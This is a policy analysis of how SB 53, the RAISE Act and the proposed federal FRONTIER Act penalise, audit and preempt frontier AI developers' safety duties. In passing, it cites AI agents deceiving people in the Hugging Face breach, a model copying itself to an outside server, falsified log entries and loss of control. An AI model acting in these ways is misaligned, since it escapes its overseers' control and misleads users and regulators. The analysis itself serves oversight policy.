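A developer that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes. DIGIT can impose the penalty after notice and a hearing, without a lawsuit by the attorney general. The daily penalty can also apply to false information in a filing, according to The National Law Review. A full year's penalty would be $365,000, or about 0.07% of $500 million in revenue. The act forbids an unregistered large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the daily penalty alone would hardly force one to stop. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson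 declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

DIGIT's annual reports begin in 2028, a year later than California's. They can be more useful, because the New York State Senate's text requires DIGIT to include any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations only about which models and companies SB 53 covers, so it need not address a weak penalty or too narrow a definition of an incident.

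### The enforcement unit and the Binghamton centre

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, propose policies, and give technical help to the office's other investigators, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The Legal 500 says it appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. James's office was still recruiting lawyers for the unit in late November, five weeks before the act takes effect.

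The unit can't investigate a breach that nobody has noticed, but it should make it easier to build a case once someone suspects a breach. A lawyer who receives a developer's test logs needs to recognize when a run is missing, and a general consumer-protection team might not know how.

In September, James had already urged people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* advises companies to expect complaints from contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The portal partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of an employee reporting channel.

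The state's other new body is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. It has $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently, and will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports. Its help could be valuable because New York requires a framework to describe its procedures "in detail", and researchers who test models for a living can tell whether a test is described specifically enough for others to recognise if the developer skipped it. It will be harder for them to tell whether the developer ran the test, because the framework won't show that.

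### How much would a penalty hurt?

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer counts as large. For a person who earns $50,000 a year, that share is $100. Many large developers earn far more than the threshold. For one with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.005% of revenue, equivalent to $2.50 for the same person.

Before legislators narrowed SB 53 in September 2025, its maximum penalty was 10% of its revenue threshold, compared with 0.2% now. New York's 2026 amendment also cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

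A developer could come out ahead financially by breaking its own framework, even if it were certain to be caught. If the framework requires two more weeks of testing before the developer can release a model that would bring in $2 million a day, waiting costs $28 million in revenue. The penalty in California for releasing the model early is at most $1 million, if a court treats the early release as one violation.

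Besides any fine, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, and customers and staff may leave if a court finds that it ignored its own safety rules. The attorney general could also bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law and ask for an order to stop the conduct. Such an order would matter far more to this developer than the fine.

A larger fine would give developers a stronger reason to promise less in their frameworks. The risk is greater in California than in New York, where a vague framework may itself be a violation.

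### How many violations is a repeated failure?

Penalties apply per violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations when a developer repeatedly misses the same duty. The count is easy in some cases, such as when a developer should have sent four quarterly summaries and sent none. It failed to transmit four documents, so it has probably committed four violations. The maximum penalty would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, where the first violation costs up to $1 million and the other three up to $3 million each.

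Violations are harder to count when a developer breaks a promise in its framework. For example, a developer might promise to retest a released model every month and then run no tests for a year.

| How a court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broken commitment | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each missed test | 12 | $12 million | $34 million |
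| Each day of the year | 365 | $365 million | $1.093 billion |

Counting each missed test as a violation seems most natural, because each month brought a separate duty with its own deadline. The developer could reply that the penalty is for failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that this describes a single failure no matter how many tests were missed. If a court agreed, missed tests after the first would add nothing to the penalty.

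Courts are unlikely to penalize each day of a violation separately. New York's legislators set a daily penalty for failing to register, which suggests they would have done the same for other violations if they had wanted to. Even if a California court did count days, it could set a small amount for each, because the penalty has to reflect the violation's severity.

The New York column is based on the assumption that the higher maximum applies to every violation after the first. A developer might argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after a court has penalised an earlier one. In the state's first lawsuit, all 12 missed tests would then count as first violations, and the maximum would be $12 million.

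False statements also raise the question of how to count violations. SB 53 penalises making a false statement, and a developer that publishes one false sentence in a system card has made one statement, even if 10,000 customers read it. Older consumer law can produce a much higher count. In *People v. Superior Court*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations of the false-advertising law by the number of people to whom the sellers had made misrepresentations. Under that approach, 10,000 readers at $2,500 each would expose the developer to $25 million in penalties, which could exceed its penalty under SB 53.

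### Who could discover a missed reassessment?

In the earlier example of the university study, published on 5 April, the developer had promised to reassess its model within 45 days. If it has done nothing by 20 May, it has broken its framework, which is a violation in both states, but there is no visible sign of the violation.

| Who might notice | What they know | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| The university researchers | The evidence, its date and the published promise | Whether the developer did the assessment |
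| Cal OES and DIGIT | Whether a summary arrived | Any summary at all, if the assessment would have covered only customers' use |
| The developer's safety staff | Probably everything | Certainty about their legal protection, if they are outside California |
| The Binghamton centre | The framework and the results of its own evaluations | The developer's internal records, unless the developer shares them |
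| The attorneys general | Whatever a subpoena produces | A reason to start looking |

Safety staff are the most likely to report violations, since California protects them if they tell the attorney general that their company broke its framework. Precise commitments help them, because an employee can easily show that the company missed a 45-day assessment deadline but would struggle to show that it failed to reassess "where appropriate".

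An outsider can also ask the developer whether it has complied with its framework. If a journalist asks on 1 June and the developer falsely replies that it has, the reply is a false statement about compliance, which is a second violation unless the developer has a good-faith defence. Neither act gives the public a right to a reply, so the developer can refuse to answer, but a refusal may interest the attorney general.

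Once an investigation begins, a missing assessment should be fairly easy to prove. The National Law Review advises developers to assign someone to each commitment in their framework and keep records of their evaluations and approvals. A company that follows this advice can produce a dated assessment within hours, so one that can't produce anything will have trouble persuading a court that it did the work.

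### Independent audits in Illinois and California

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, because legislators in both states dropped the audit requirements that were in earlier drafts. An independent auditor could find a missing assessment without a tip, by reading the framework and asking to see the assessment.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with requirements similar to those in California and New York, but adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. The audits become mandatory in 2028. Most large developers offer the same models and use the same framework nationwide, so an audit for Illinois could reveal a breach that also matters in the other two states.

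A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own rules. A developer that promised to reassess its model within 45 days and took 60 would fail, while a competitor with an equally dangerous model would pass if it had made no such promise.

Two laws California passed in 2026 prepare for broader checks. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

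The standards for independence address a conflict of interest, since auditors chosen and paid by developers may lose clients if they report too many failures. A developer can also limit what outsiders examine. When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face breach, it restricted them to activity between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May, according to Mission Local. An auditor with a legal right to see earlier records might have learned how the company responded to those first signs.

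On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that would make outside checks compulsory. A group of advisers, including the AI governance scholars Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, helped develop them. Under the proposals, the state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. SB 813 and AB 1405 apparently don't already require testing, since the group proposed making it compulsory. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

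### The Carnegie study's advice to California

Some improvements could come from how California implements SB 53 as written. In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, Ziosi and 12 co-authors identify several early choices that will shape the state's oversight for years, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should decide which incident reports need attention first.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a developer but sets no deadline or order for the reviews, so triage matters. A report that a model has copied itself to an outside server should not wait behind an older one about a few falsified log entries. The level of detail in a developer's framework also affects enforcement, because the attorney general can prove a breach only if it is clear what the framework required. No California agency can set that level by regulation, so the state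 would probably have to rely on guidance or on the cases the attorney general chooses to bring.

The study also urges California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the organisations able to test developers' claims, and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It reasonably defends SB 53 as a source of evidence for later laws, but that evidence will be poor if nobody checks whether companies supply it honestly.

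Three contributors to the study have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in its recommendations. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the working group behind SB 53, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, is at OpenAI. According to the study, all three finished their work on it before moving. Their new jobs don't make the advice wrong, but Cuéllar and Ball helped shape recommendations on how closely the state should check frontier developers, and both now work for such developers.

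## Could federal law replace the state duties?

Congress could replace most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but had not done so by early December 2026. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules. A court could strike down either act, but the president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

### California's substitute for incident reports

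Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document by adopting a regulation. The federal document must meet two conditions:

- its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's;
- its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

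A developer that wants to use the designated federal standard must declare this to Cal OES. After that, meeting the standard counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section, and failing to meet it violates SB 53, even if the standard is guidance that no federal agency can enforce.

Suppose Cal OES designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and a developer declared its intent to follow that rule. If the developer discovered an incident on 10 April and reported it on 20 April, it would meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline but violate SB 53 by missing the federal one. The developer could return to the state deadline for later incidents by revoking its declaration. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the two conditions, for example because Congress weakens it.

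The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might learn less about incidents than it does now. The substitution covers only the incident-reporting section, so a developer would still have to review its framework, publish transparency reports and send internal-use summaries under section 22757.12.

It is unconfirmed whether Cal OES has designated anything, or whether New York has an equivalent route. A California designation would not excuse a developer from reporting to DIGIT.

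### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Congress can override state law by statute, which lawyers call preemption. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day.

Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

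The word "new" could cause a dispute. California might argue that its duties aren't new because they were already in force when Congress acted. The summary is evidence against that reading, but it isn't part of the bill. Congress could avoid the argument by deleting "new".

If section 9 applies to existing laws, it would probably displace both states' duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reporting, along with New York's registration system. California's protections for employees would probably remain in force, because the bill covers disclosures by a developer, and an employee who goes to the attorney general is not the developer. The bill also preserves generally applicable laws, so California could continue its consumer-protection case against OpenAI.

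### What the bill would put in their place

The FRONTIER Act copies much of the states' wording, including the annual framework review and the 30-day deadline for justifying a material change. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, and could sue over violations.

| Subject | California and New York | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
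|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights, or loss of control of a model, with nobody hurt | Generally not reportable | Reportable within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Quarterly internal-use summary | Covers any assessment the developer makes | Covers "an assessment", which suggests that the developer must make one |
| Independent compliance audit | None | Yearly for large frontier developers |
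| False statements | Ban covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Ban covers only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports |
| New evidence about an unchanged model | No new transparency report | No new transparency report |
| Power to suspend a dangerous model | None | The Secretary of Commerce may do so if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York; large developers only | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues; all frontier developers |

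The bill's wider definition of an incident would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control, because it doesn't require an injury. OpenAI would then not have needed to answer the harder question of what its agents' deception showed about catastrophic risk.

The bill would also strengthen oversight of models already on sale. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess its safety practices continuously. That organisation would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months and recommend corrections. If researchers showed that a released model deceived its users, the organisation could ask what the developer had done about it, regardless of the commitments in the developer's framework.

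The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

The ban on false statements is much weaker than the states' bans. A developer that carelessly told a hospital its monitoring was reliable would not violate it, because the statement was neither in a transparency report nor knowingly false. Consumer-protection law would then be the main remedy.

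The definition of a large developer would also change to require more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with $300 million in yearly revenue that met the spending threshold would owe the full set of duties for the first time. A profitable conglomerate that had spent only $600 million on AI would no longer owe them.

The timing is a more serious problem. Section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, states could lose the power to enforce their framework duties that day, while the federal duty might not begin until 1 March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August 2027 to create the channel for incident reports. In the meantime, a developer might not have to report an incident to anyone except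 in an emergency.

### Other proposals in Congress

Trahan is rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary proposing "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

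It isn't clear how to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the bill's 72-hour deadline, but California's ban on false statements is stronger. If courts compared the laws duty by duty, California would lose its deadline and keep its ban. If they compared whole laws, the bill might replace all of SB 53 or none of it.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. Section 121 of the draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could preempt the three states' frontier laws. A state could argue that requiring a transparency report on deployment doesn't regulate development,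 but that argument is harder to make for a framework that governs testing during training.

The draft also copied many of the states' safety provisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects, which won the Act some support, but the preemption has no expiry date.

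Another bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, would preserve state powers by repealing the president's order against state AI laws. This description comes from an unsigned web article, *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*, which is weak evidence for the bill's details. Repealing the order would not change any duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the order never suspended those duties.

All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. Democrats will then control both houses, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for frontier AI safety laws, but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

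### What the executive order can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order also directed officials to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

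An executive order directs federal officials. It can have government lawyers challenge a state law in court, but a judge must find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal law before blocking it. Developers therefore had to comply with SB 53 throughout 2026. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

The administration has also looked for a conflict between state AI laws and existing federal law. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory would be especially hard to apply to SB 53, because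 a company can normally publish a safety framework and obey federal consumer law at the same time.

Political pressure can block state duties without a court ruling, particularly before a bill passes. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, the White House told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have already passed, so repealing either one would take a new law in its state.

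### Could a court strike the acts down?

Neither act appears to have faced a lawsuit by early December 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced that law in May before any court had ruled, so those cases did not settle whether a state may regulate AI developers in this way.

A challenger could argue that the acts burden commerce between states, which the Constitution leaves mainly to Congress. For example, a Texas developer that sells its model nationwide would have to write a framework to comply with California's law. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on the sale of pork, although most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and their duties are similar enough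 for one framework to satisfy both. New York has a further defence because its act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

The free speech argument is stronger. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak, though courts allow many requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. A transparency report includes facts, such as a release date, but also judgements, such as whether the risk of a catastrophe is low.

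In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a rule requiring online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 also forces developers to give opinions on a disputed subject. The state could reply that SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not lawful speech as the earlier rule did. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own tests and reach their own conclusions.

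A court could block the risk summaries in transparency reports but leave incident reporting in force. Incident reports resemble the accident reports that governments require in many industries, so they would be easier to defend than published opinions about risk. A ruling on California's act wouldn't bind the federal courts in New York.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

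The accord changes no duty under either state act. An agreement of this kind cannot preempt state law, and Cal OES could hardly designate it as a substitute for incident reporting, since it mainly covers controls and audits. The accord could still have indirect effects. If a company promised in its SB 53 framework to use the external auditor, the promise would become binding in California. If a company falsely told customers that it had appointed an auditor, the state could sue.

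### One national rule, or state duties in the meantime?

The bill's sponsors want a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). This concern is fair for AI laws in general, but it has less force here because the main duties fall on a few very large companies and the two states' texts nearly match.

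CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws generally, so it is of little use for judging the cost of a safety framework or an incident report.

A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders and that federal agencies know more about national security. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, opposes broad preemption but told the same panel that the federal government should handle these risks.

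Fiefia objects to stopping the states from acting. He and 202 other state lawmakers wrote to oppose the June draft's three-year freeze, and he told the panel that three years "is a lifetime in AI". In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. States have acted, but Congress has still not passed a national standard for frontier models.

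EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Companies might still face different rules in different states, but they could often comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline.

The case for keeping the state duties is strongest during the changeover to federal law. Even someone who wants a single national rule has little reason to end California's incident reports before the Commerce Department can receive its own. Congress could avoid a gap by delaying preemption of each state duty until developers have to comply with its federal replacement.
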